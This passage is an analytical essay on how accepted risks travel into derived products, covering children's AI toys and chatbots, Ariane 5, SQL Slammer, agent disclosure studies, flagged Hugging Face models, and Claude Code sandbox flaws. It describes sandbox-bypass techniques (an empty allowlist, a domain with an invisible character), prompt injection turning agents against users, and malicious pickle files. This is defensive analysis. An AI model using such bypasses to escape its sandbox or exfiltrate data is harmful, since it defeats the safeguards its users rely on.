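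Forgetting earlier parts of a conversation kept Miko 3 from drifting toward sex or weapons, but in the Gemini chatbot it removed the context that would have made a later question alarming. A company that copied Miko's approach to fix the weakness in long conversations could therefore miss signs of risk, a danger OpenAI is trying to reduce with its safety summaries. A better design would probably retain those signs while preventing the rest of the conversation from weakening its rules, but that is harder to build than a chatbot that retains everything or nothing.

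Google replied that it has specific policies and safeguards for users under 18, consults outside experts and keeps improving its protections. It also acknowledged problems with some of Gemini's responses, according to Vitrina's *Gemini’s AI*, a secondhand summary. Google's reply addresses the complaint about individual failures better than the complaint about the design, because a company can keep improving a filter and still have a product that most of its users cannot read.

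Google reconsidered privacy and the most obvious kinds of harmful content for its child users, much as Anthropic reconsidered approval prompts for Cowork. Google seems to have looked less closely at how children read, how much they differ by age and what kind of answer helps them. Common Sense Media points out that Google built the adult chatbot to give detailed answers, and that more detail is often the wrong response to a child. Detailed answers are a strength in the original product, so an engineer looking for inherited flaws could easily overlook the problem.

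Common Sense Media did not publish failure rates in its assessment, so it is hard to say how often a child would run into these problems. It recommends that children aged 5 and under use no chatbots and that those aged 6 to 12 use them only with an adult supervising. This again makes the parent the main safeguard, but a parent who turns on a children's version may well assume that it needs less supervision than the adult one.

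Google has also adapted the chatbot for schools. Common Sense Media (2026) tested this version in January and found that it was the consumer chatbot with features added to comply with school privacy laws. Administrators can mark groups of students as under 18. The assessors rated the product's handling of data low risk but its transparency and accountability high risk. Google's adaptation was strongest on privacy, probably because companies that sell to schools must meet specific legal requirements in that area.

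### Shops and legislatures step in

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, one of the groups, told Daily Voice that they had turned to retailers because the US government was moving too slowly. Amazon first replied that it required sellers to comply with the law. Ten days later, it was removing many AI toys and introducing strict checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026), which compared the checks to what Amazon might require for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

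A retailer can demand test results from the toy maker, refuse products from companies that won't provide them, and stop a toy from returning to its shelves with a different model inside. OpenAI could do none of this for Kumma once FoloToy had changed suppliers. But a retailer knows even less about the model than the toy maker does, and its checks will help only if they include long conversations.

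A new California law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys to children under 16, Belsky reported on 2 December in *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026). The pause begins on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). Advocates want other states to follow, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) describes their campaign for bans during the holiday season. Public Citizen has drafted a model bill that would prohibit all AI toys.

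A pause would keep these products from children until somebody has checked the model, regardless of who should have done it. It is a blunt measure because it treats Curio's rocket, which mostly kept to its limits, the same as Alilo's bunny, which failed two years in a row. It may also delay toys that would help children. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, though they note that researchers want specialized systems for such work. But nobody yet knows how growing up with an artificial friend affects a small child, and it is worth delaying talking toys for a few years to find out more.

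For chatbots that are not in toys, California chose restrictions instead. A law named after Adam Raine, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets time limits for minors and requires chatbots to have safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The time limits may also reduce the weakness OpenAI described in 2025, because safeguards have less time to weaken in a short conversation. The effect depends on how short the limits are, since Kumma gave its worst answers in conversations of an hour or less.

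Laws for children's products also have to define which products are for children. If they rely on the age label, sellers can avoid the rules by changing the label and have little reason to change the toy. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colorful AI toys that were labeled 13+ but whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found more than 50 AI toys on the company's US site, and many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving the age range as 16 to 18.

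## Two earlier software cases: Ariane 5 and SQL Slammer

Most of the internal decisions in the AI cases are unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether the Cowork team had seen Rehberger's report or what Google's reviewers knew about Windsurf. Two older software failures are better documented. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself because of guidance software taken from its predecessor, and an independent board worked out how engineers came to leave the fault in place. In 2003 SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), spread worldwide through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Researchers measured its spread, and a former Microsoft manager later described some of the choices that had left so many people exposed.

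### A guidance system that had worked on Ariane 4

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) set out the board's findings about six weeks later.

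The fault was in the inertial reference system, which calculates which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The unit's own computer takes readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers and sends the results to the rocket's main computer, which steers by swiveling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and the other running alongside it, ready to take over. Their design, particularly their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

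One part of the software aligns the unit before launch. It assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 4, engineers kept it running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the ground equipment had time to take back control. Otherwise they would have had to restart the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might have closed. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

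Ariane 5's launch preparation was different, so the rocket didn't need the feature. Its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", and the Board presumed that they didn't want to change working software unless the change was proven necessary. That rule is sensible because any change can introduce new errors. But the feature could still fail, and it now ran for about 40 seconds of the flight without serving any purpose.

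### Four protected variables and three unprotected ones

The engineers knew this kind of failure was possible. The software converted several quantities from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large numbers, to a 16-bit format, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A value outside that range caused an error, and the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error.

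The engineers analyzed every operation that could go wrong in this way and found seven variables at risk. They added protective code for four of them. They left the other three unprotected because extra code takes processing time and the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that each of these three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, an internal measure of alignment accuracy that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed.

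This was a risk acceptance, based mainly on the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay small. On Ariane 4 it did, because the rocket's path in the first 40 seconds kept the value safely within the limit.

Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 and followed a different path, so its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizontal bias grew in proportion to that speed. Any value above about 6,550 on Ariane 4, a fifth of the limit, would then have exceeded the limit on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 used the same conversion, even though the reason for leaving it unprotected no longer held.

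The Lions Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The Board did not explain that decision, but it meant a supplier could meet every requirement without checking whether the new rocket would exceed the old limit.

The decision was flawed even before the rocket changed. The Board also found that the designers had never fully analyzed what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, although the function ran after lift-off on Ariane 4 too. Their assumption held on Ariane 4 partly by luck. Successful flights could not have revealed this, because an assumption that is right by luck produces the same results as a well-tested one until conditions change.

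Later engineers would also have had trouble finding the decision. The source code protected four conversions and left three unprotected, with no direct justification for the difference. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to this, but the reasoning was in the project's documents, where it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

### The flight, second by second

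The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −3 seconds | Both units entered flight mode, with the alignment function due to run for another 50 seconds |
| About 7 seconds | The rocket lifted off |
| 36.7 seconds | The horizontal bias exceeded the limit in the backup unit, whose computer shut down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit shut down for the same reason |
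| Immediately afterwards | The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, swinging the nozzles to their extreme positions |
| 39 seconds | The rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system |

The alignment function failed about ten seconds before it would have stopped at 47 seconds. The rocket had been flying normally, but the main computer steered hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

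The backup was in effect a compensating control for random hardware failures, since two units are unlikely to suffer the same broken part at the same moment. It could not protect against this fault, a design error that both units contained. The Board traced the problem to a culture within the Ariane program of planning only for random failures, which assumed that a computer reporting an error was probably broken and should hand over to its backup. Here, two working computers shut down, although they could have kept sending their best estimates of which way the rocket was pointing.

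### How the tests missed the error

The project rigorously tested the unit against environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran it mainly because the requirements omitted the trajectory, which had also kept the designers from seeing the problem.

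Another opportunity came in the simulations of complete flights. The original plan was to include the real units, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models. It had four reasons:

- The units should already have passed their own tests.
- The artificial signals would not be precise enough to check navigation.
- Only a model could simulate equipment failures.
- The units and the simulator worked at different speeds, which would complicate connecting them.

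The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but objected that a full simulation is supposed to check the whole system for its particular use, which neither separate tests nor earlier flights on Ariane 4 could do. Ariane 4's record was very little evidence of how the software would behave on a trajectory that Ariane 4 had never flown. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

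Several of the Board's fourteen recommendations concern assumptions rather than code. The Board asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption about the values their software would receive, and to check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It asked them to give the documents that justified a decision as much attention as the code, and to have outside reviewers examine the substance of the arguments. It also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. If the guidance unit's specification had included a maximum horizontal bias, an engineer on Ariane 5 could have compared it with the planned trajectory.

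Ariane 5 changed the conditions in which the software was used but not the expertise of its users, so the case can't show how a control weakens when less skilled people have to operate it. The false assumption was also unusually easy to test, because it was about a number that a simulation could check. A company that assumes its users will recognize a suspicious command has no such number to check. Attackers also look for weak points in AI agents, whereas none was searching for Ariane's unprotected variable. The Ariane partners missed the error even though their task was easier in these respects.

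However, one failure is weak evidence of how often such reviews fail, because reused software that works doesn't lead to an inquiry. Lions points out that reviews in a program of this size deal successfully with thousands of potential problems.

### A database inside other programs

Slammer is closer than Ariane 5 to the AI cases because the flawed software reached new users. Companies ran the database program SQL Server 2000 on their servers, usually with a trained administrator in charge. Microsoft also offered a desktop version, MSDE 2000, that other firms could build into their own products. Someone who installed an accounting package might install a database server without knowing it. The security magazine CSO reported that about 130 products from other companies contained MSDE. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) adds that the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned of affected code in some medical,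 pharmaceutical and photographic equipment. Several of Microsoft's own products also contained MSDE, and one of them, Application Center 2000, installed it by default.

Both versions had a service that helped other computers connect to the database. A computer normally sent the service a one-byte message to request a list of available connections. But the service did not properly check the message's length, so a long message could overflow the memory set aside for it (a buffer overflow). An attacker could use this flaw, without needing a password, to send a message that the computer would partly run as a program.

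According to CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, Microsoft learned of this one on 31 May 2002. Panko gives the date as 17 July. Microsoft published a patch on 24 July and rated it critical.

The worm appeared 185 days later, on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, using traffic that reached networks they and others monitored. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into one message. It sent copies of itself to random addresses as fast as each infected computer's connection allowed, whereas Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply.

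The number of machines infected by Slammer initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. At that rate, spreading from one machine to 75,000 would take a little over two minutes, but the worm's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. It reached its full rate of more than 55 million scans per second in about three minutes and infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever contacting a monitored address.

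The worm overloaded networks and disabled databases, though it carried no instructions to delete or steal anything. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working, most South Korean broadband customers lost their connections, and emergency dispatchers outside Seattle went back to paper. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

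### Who could install the patch?

Panko thinks it was professionally unacceptable for administrators to ignore a critical patch for six months, but he also describes how hard Microsoft had made it to install. Administrators had to make many of the changes by hand, and they had learned from earlier patches that a repair could break a working system. A version that was much easier to install came out only about a week before the worm.

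Microsoft also reintroduced the flaw. In October 2002, three months after one of its teams had fixed the vulnerable file, another team released a correction for an unrelated memory problem in SQL Server. According to CSO, that team had used an old copy of the file, so installing the correction could overwrite the repaired version.

MSDE was even harder to patch. Hal Berenson, who had overseen it at Microsoft, wrote in *Microsoft Trustworthy Computing (TwC)* (2012) that Microsoft's installation technology let software makers embed MSDE's installer in their own. A patch then usually had to come through the software maker's product, which made the embedded copies "near unpatchable". Users who knew about the flaw might not know they had MSDE, and even those who did might have to wait for the software maker to release a patch.

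Careful customers could still be exposed. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but desktop computers running MSDE became infected and congested its network. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on his company's network were vulnerable.

The companies that built MSDE into their products could have closed this gap. CERT/CC notified Microsoft of the flaw in May 2002, but it contacted the other software makers on its list only after the worm struck, many of them in March 2003, and most sent no statement. They could have learned of the flaw sooner from Microsoft's public bulletin. One of them, BindView, said it had given customers a tool for finding vulnerable systems about 24 hours after the July announcement. VIGILANTe, which supplied MSDE with its SecureScan NX product, reported a new installer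 with the corrected version only after the worm. Copies it sold between July and January may well have contained the publicly known flaw.

Users of the hidden copies also got misleading reassurance. Microsoft told customers that "typical home users' computers are not affected", but someone who did not know they had a copy would not have known that their computer was an exception. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) suggested that only certain products containing MSDE were at risk, because not all of them listened to the network by default. But Microsoft's *How to help secure network connectivity for SQL Server 2000 local databases* says that earlier versions listened on the port the worm used, whatever their settings. Microsoft's account is probably more reliable, since it wrote the software. If so, a product maker that had turned off network connections would still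 have left its customers exposed.

Slammer differs from the AI cases because Microsoft had fixed the flaw rather than accepting it, but the fix did not reach the people who needed it. The case is therefore less useful for understanding how companies accept risks than for understanding what happens after they stop accepting them. AI companies can often deliver fixes more easily than Microsoft could, since they run their models on their own servers and can change them for everyone at once. They lose that advantage when a toy maker stays on an older model, or when a product runs its sandbox on the user's computer, as Cowork's did.

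### The blank password

Microsoft knowingly left another weakness in MSDE. Slammer did not use it, but it resembles the AI cases more closely than the buffer overflow does.

SQL Server began as a Sybase product that shipped with a blank administrator password. Microsoft kept that default when it adapted the program for Windows. Many customers never set a password, and millions of lines of their code came to depend on not having one. Berenson wanted to change this, but his team had more pressing problems in one version and was wary of breaking customers' programs. As a compromise, SQL Server 2000 still allowed a blank password, but the person installing it had to make a deliberate effort to choose one. The team also wanted a warning whenever someone connected without a password, but the management tools were behind schedule and shipped without it. Berenson writes that this was an acceptable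 trade-off by the standards of the time.

The compromise relied on a person answering the installer's questions, but MSDE often installed silently as part of another product. Its installer could not accept a password because the underlying technology, Windows Installer, would have written it to a log file in plain text. MSDE therefore started with no password and left the other product's installer, or the user, to set one. The SQL Server team raised the problem with the Windows Installer team, which postponed the fix to a future release.

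Microsoft strengthened a control for administrators while shipping the same database, without that control, to people who did not know they were running it. Anthropic did notice that approval prompts made for programmers would not suit Cowork's users, but it overlooked the allowlist. This account of the password relies mainly on what one manager, Berenson, remembered about a decade later, but he had little reason to invent a failure for which he was partly responsible. Panko, writing within weeks of the worm, also noted that MSDE did not require a password.

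### What Microsoft changed

After Slammer, Microsoft relied less on users to find and protect their own copies. Service Pack 3a turned off network connections by default in new installations of MSDE, since a database that served only programs on the same computer did not need them. Upgraded installations kept their old setting unless someone asked for a change. Berenson saw the new default as a real retreat from the ease of use that had guided the product's design, because anyone who wanted to connect from another computer now had an extra step.

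Microsoft kept this idea in the next version, SQL Server 2005, and matched the default to each edition's likely users. According to Microsoft's *Surface Area Configuration for Services and Connections*, remote connections were off by default in the Express edition, MSDE's successor, but on in the editions meant for company servers. Anthropic later did the reverse with code execution in Claude.ai, where network access was on by default for individuals and off for new Enterprise customers.

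Microsoft handled the old copies differently, through a large Windows update called Windows XP Service Pack 2. According to Microsoft's *A message stating that an instance of SQL Server is vulnerable to*, the update disabled the network ports of any unpatched SQL Server or MSDE it found. This worked even if the user had never heard of MSDE and the maker of the other product had done nothing. It could also interrupt a product that relied on those ports until someone installed the missing patch. Microsoft was therefore putting security ahead of compatibility, which Berenson considers the biggest change of those years. In June 2005 the company introduced Microsoft Update, which extended its Windows update service to Office and other products.

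Microsoft also changed how it decided whether software was ready to release. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a final security review by a team independent of the developers. The reviewers had to recheck bugs that were first identified as security problems and later dismissed, to confirm that the dismissals were correct. They also had to check whether the product could withstand flaws newly reported in similar software. Such a review could have caught the outdated file in the October correction, if it covered small repairs as well as major releases. The process began with the company's wider security campaign in 2002, so Slammer was not its only cause.

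Microsoft's patch did not reach every copy of the vulnerable software. Sophos' *SQL Slammer 10 Years Later* cites figures from the security company Dell SecureWorks showing that the worm was still attacking computers throughout 2012, a decade after the patch was published.

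## Do warnings and system cards follow a component into new products?

Microsoft warned its customers about SQL Server six months before the Slammer worm, but the warning did little to help people who didn't know they had MSDE inside another program. Warnings about AI components can fail to reach users in the same way. A developer may describe a model's weakness in a system card or publish a security notice about a library, but a company that builds on the component may not pass the warning on to its own users.

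Single cases can't show how often that happens, because researchers and journalists mostly write about products in which something went wrong. Two larger studies from 2026 help, one of what companies publish about their agents and one of flawed models reused in other people's software.

### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. The agents had to be able to plan and act with little supervision, attract wide interest or come from a prominent developer, and work "with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise", so people without technical skills can use most of them. The index also includes Claude Code because it can do general work as well as programming.

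Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing the agents. A colleague checked each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields cover safety topics such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents.

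| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Companies disclosed much more in the other 1,110 fields, which cover matters such as price, ownership and technical design. Only 92 of these fields, about 8%, were empty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.

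Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT agent and the Gemini product as having a dedicated card, so the number depends on what qualifies.) All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. No company that built its agent on another company's model had a system card for the agent.

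Nearly all the agents studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a weakness in one family can reach many products at once. Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in this, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its memory and what it may do without asking, and a model's system card can't cover those for products the model's maker has never seen. A buyer who reads only the model's card may feel safer than the evidence justifies.

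HubSpot's Breeze illustrates the gap. Businesses use its templates to build their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. By default, a new agent asks for approval before it acts, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot lists security certificates and a test by an outside firm, but Staufer and colleagues did not find the test's methods or results. Knowledge about Kumma was similarly split between FoloToy and OpenAI.

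The Index's main limitation is that an empty field doesn't mean nobody did the work, since a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers marked unconfirmed absences "None found" and confirmed ones "None". They also left out whatever a company had published about the underlying model. That suits the question of whether a product has its own documents, but it makes some products look less documented than a buyer would find them. The researchers read sources only in English and Mandarin.

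The Index also stops at 31 December 2025, twelve days before Anthropic launched Cowork. OpenAI has since published its appendix on Dots, so at least one more agent now has published tests of its own, though its developer again also makes the model. Without a recount, it is unclear whether companies that build on other companies' models have started publishing such tests.

### Flagged models in other people's software

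The Index covers finished products, while *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts from the components on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models that anyone can download. A security company, Protect AI, scans these models and lists the ones it considers dangerous. By January 2026 the list had 16,977 entries.

Many of the warnings concern a file format called pickle. A pickle file can contain program code as well as data, and the code may run as soon as somebody loads the file, so a malicious model can take over a computer before the model produces any output. Other flagged models have hidden behavior built into their structure or contain operations that can do damage when the model runs.

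Nguyen and colleagues searched the code of public GitHub projects for the exact name of each flagged model, then looked for software packages that came from those projects. On Hugging Face, they looked for models made by training a flagged model further (fine-tuning) and for web applications that used flagged models.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
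| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most flagged models did not appear in any of the GitHub code, but some had spread widely. One of these, a small model that judges whether text expresses positive or negative sentiment, had more than 655,000 downloads, although Protect AI had flagged its pickle file.

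The researchers found 594 references to this model in 449 projects. Five of these projects distributed container images (ready-to-run copies of a program) that included the model. One of the five, Activepieces, uses the model in a plug-in and publishes images from the same code. Someone who installs one of these programs has no particular reason to visit the model's Hugging Face page, where the warning appears.

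Other developers had fine-tuned the model into 24 new ones, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Several triggered warnings about their pickle files, but Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of them, so a developer who chose an unchecked one would have seen no warning. The model was also in 82 public web applications.

This doesn't prove that an attacker could break into the 449 projects. A program may name a model in its code but never load it, or may load it in a way that blocks any hidden code. Hugging Face made the flagged model with the most references (976 in 350 projects) for automated testing, and few people would run it in a real product. The warnings also come from automatic scans, which can be wrong. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the true spread could be larger.

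Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, and found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the specific problem in the warning. Of these, 533 involved files that can run code when loaded. In 272 of those cases, the programmer used a loading function with no safeguard against this, and in the other 261, the programmer omitted or switched off an available safeguard. The researchers did not run the programs, so these findings are not proof of a successful attack, but they are much better evidence than a model's name alone. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted included a check of where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

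Many of these programmers may never have seen a warning, because a programmer can download a model with a single line of code, without opening its page. For ordinary software libraries, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare the libraries in a project with public lists of known flaws and alert the programmer to any match. Models have no mature equivalent. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, had the same difficulty when they collected known problems in 3,859 applications and their components. They could look up flaws in libraries in a public database, but had to search users' discussions for problems in models, datasets and the applications themselves.

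Better records would help, but people would still have to act on them. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 63,243 publicly accessible language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely.

### A public record for the library but not for Claude Code

One case from Anthropic's own software shows how far the record of a flaw can travel with a component. Claude Code gets its sandbox from sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic also publishes for other developers. Users can give the sandbox an allowlist for network access. An empty list gave the agent access to the whole internet, although it should have blocked all access according to Anthropic's documentation.

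In *allowedDomains*, Guan (2025) traces the flaw to one line of code, which turned on the library's network restrictions only if the list of approved addresses had at least one entry. Users who left the list empty to get the strictest setting therefore got no protection. The sandbox worked properly with one approved address, so anyone who tested it that way would have found nothing wrong.

According to Guan, another developer raised the flaw on GitHub on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it to Anthropic three days later, demonstrating it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. Claude Code's release notes described the change as a correction to "proxy DNS resolution" and did not mention security.

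Anthropic then obtained a CVE number for the flaw. Security teams and automated tools use CVE, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities, to find out what they need to update. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the record as published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, names only Sandbox Runtime and rates the flaw's severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. Guan asked for a second record for Claude Code. Anthropic refused, saying "The root cause is in the library."

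There is a good case for Anthropic's answer, since the mistake was in one place, one correction fixed it, and two records might suggest two flaws. The warning also follows the library to programmers who reuse it. A company that had built sandbox-runtime into its own product could easily find the record. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the flaw under the library's name in a database that GitLab's scanning tool uses to check projects.

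In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan objects that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. Guan also points to a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. Both React and Next.js, a product built on it, received CVE numbers, and the companies behind them, Meta and Vercel, each published a warning.

The comparison is imperfect because Meta and Vercel are separate companies with their own customers to inform, whereas Anthropic makes both the library and Claude Code. This weakens the argument for a second number but strengthens the one for a notice, since Anthropic knew its own product contained the library and could have said so in the release notes.

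Users still need that notice when updates are automatic. An update fixes the flaw from then on, but a company that had relied on an empty list in November would also want to search its network logs and replace any passwords the agent could have leaked. It would do neither if it thought the sandbox had been working. Guan also seems to regard the notice as the more important point. In *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), Guan accepts that vendors can reasonably differ over whether to issue CVEs, but insists that they must tell users about the risk.

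The low rating is also hard for Claude Code users to interpret. On its own, sandbox-runtime confines whatever program its owner runs in it. In Claude Code, that program is an agent that prompt injection can turn against its user. A standard record has no obvious field for this difference. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language models or related software in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. The standard fields include the affected package, its versions, the severity and the type of coding mistake, but none indicates whether a language model is involved or helps an attacker reach the flaw.

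Anthropic has not reported sandbox flaws consistently. It filed a later one, CVE-2026-39861, under Claude Code's own name, with a public advisory that GitLab reproduces, but it gave no CVE number to another that it fixed in March 2026. To exploit that flaw, an attacker could send the sandbox an address that ended in an approved name, such as google.com, with an invisible character in the middle. The filter checked the ending and approved the address, but the operating system stopped reading at the invisible character and connected to the attacker's site. Anthropic told Lyons that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, and that the correction was visible in the library's public code. The correction is public, but few users read code changes to learn about past flaws in their sandbox.

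Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with public information in all eight safety fields. The Index records whether a company has published something on a subject, so a product can do well there and still have had a flaw its users never heard about.

### System cards, help pages and vulnerability records

People looking for a component's flaws usually check one of three documents, each written for a different purpose.

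| | Model's system card | Product's help page | Vulnerability record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | A model and sometimes an agent | One product and its settings | One flaw in named software |
| Useful to a later product team | How often attacks succeeded in the developer's tests | Which precautions the earlier product left to its users | Which versions have the flaw and which one fixes it |
| Useful to a buyer | Whether the developer tested for a danger at all | What to avoid and which settings to change | Whether to update, if the buyer knows the software is there |
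| Usually missing | Results for products that other companies build | The exact flaw behind the advice | Other products that contain the software |

An attack rate in a system card would have shown the Cowork team that hidden instructions sometimes work, but it would not have revealed the upload route in Claude.ai, where Anthropic's own address accepted files with a stranger's key. The help page's general warning did not describe the route either. A vulnerability record could have described it exactly, but Anthropic would first have had to treat Rehberger's report as a vulnerability, which it initially did not.

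The help page's advice to watch Claude carried over to Cowork, whose users were even less able to act on it. Copying a warning into a new product is much quicker than checking whether the new users can follow it, and the copied warning makes the product appear to have dealt with the risk.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest creating machine-readable records for models, along with a list of the AI components in each product. A warning about a model could then reach the developers of every model fine-tuned from it and every application that uses it. This would probably have helped with the sentiment model, most of whose derivatives had no scan results of their own. It would help less with a flaw that a company has knowingly accepted, because the next team would learn from the alert that the flaw exists but not why the first team accepted it.

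None of the three kinds of document includes that reasoning. Google's known-issues page for Antigravity came closer, but it also left out the intended users. A few lines on the assumptions behind the decision would fill the gap. A team planning a version for accountants could then see that the original decision was made with programmers in mind.

### Reports on catastrophic risk

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are much longer, under its policy on dangerous model capabilities. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic says it concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August edition covers three: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. A buyer can't rely on a finding of low risk in such a report to judge whether an office assistant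 can leak a tax return.

METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI models, had the same focus when it reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. It then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another update if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. Product teams could usefully make a similar commitment by stating in advance what would make them reconsider an accepted risk.

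## Company launch reviews, and a release decision that was reopened

US government agencies already have to plan for changes that would require them to reopen a decision about risk. They follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which covers the computer systems they run or rely on. The 2018 edition is a useful standard for judging AI companies' launch reviews because it applies to ordinary flaws, such as a carelessly chosen network setting, as well as to disasters.

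### How an agency accepts a risk

Before an agency turns on a new system, its staff work out how much harm a failure could do, choose safeguards to match, and have an assessor test them. The results go to an authorizing official, a senior manager accountable for the system's risks. The official can refuse to authorize the system or sign the authorization and accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. A deputy can do most of the preparation, but only the official can sign.

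The official also receives a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. For each one, it gives the intended repair, the resources needed and the expected completion date. The unfixed flaws are therefore part of what the official accepts, and a later team can look them up.

Some authorizations expire on a fixed date, while others continue as long as the agency keeps monitoring the system. A significant change can lead the agency to reopen either kind of decision early. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect security or privacy, such as new software, new types of information or a new business function. Its examples don't include less skilled users, but the list is open-ended, and new users often arrive because a system has a new function.

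Under NIST's rules, the signature approving the coding agent would not cover the office assistant the company made from it, because the assistant has a new function and can read contracts and tax returns. An official would have to review the open weaknesses, which would include prompt injection, and decide whether office workers could understand the approval prompt.

NIST also lets an agency use a cloud service that another agency has authorized. The agency can rely on the existing evidence, but its own official must review that evidence and sign an approval for the new use. If Google had followed this procedure for Windsurf's code, someone at Google would have asked for the open security reports before accepting the risk.

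The procedure can easily become a formality. An official with dozens of packages to sign may read few of them closely, and an agency can postpone the same repair year after year. But even a careless signature leaves a record with a name, a list of known flaws and a set of dates. By contrast, the Lions Board had to reconstruct the Ariane decision from project documents that obscured the reasoning.

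### What the AI companies' frameworks cover

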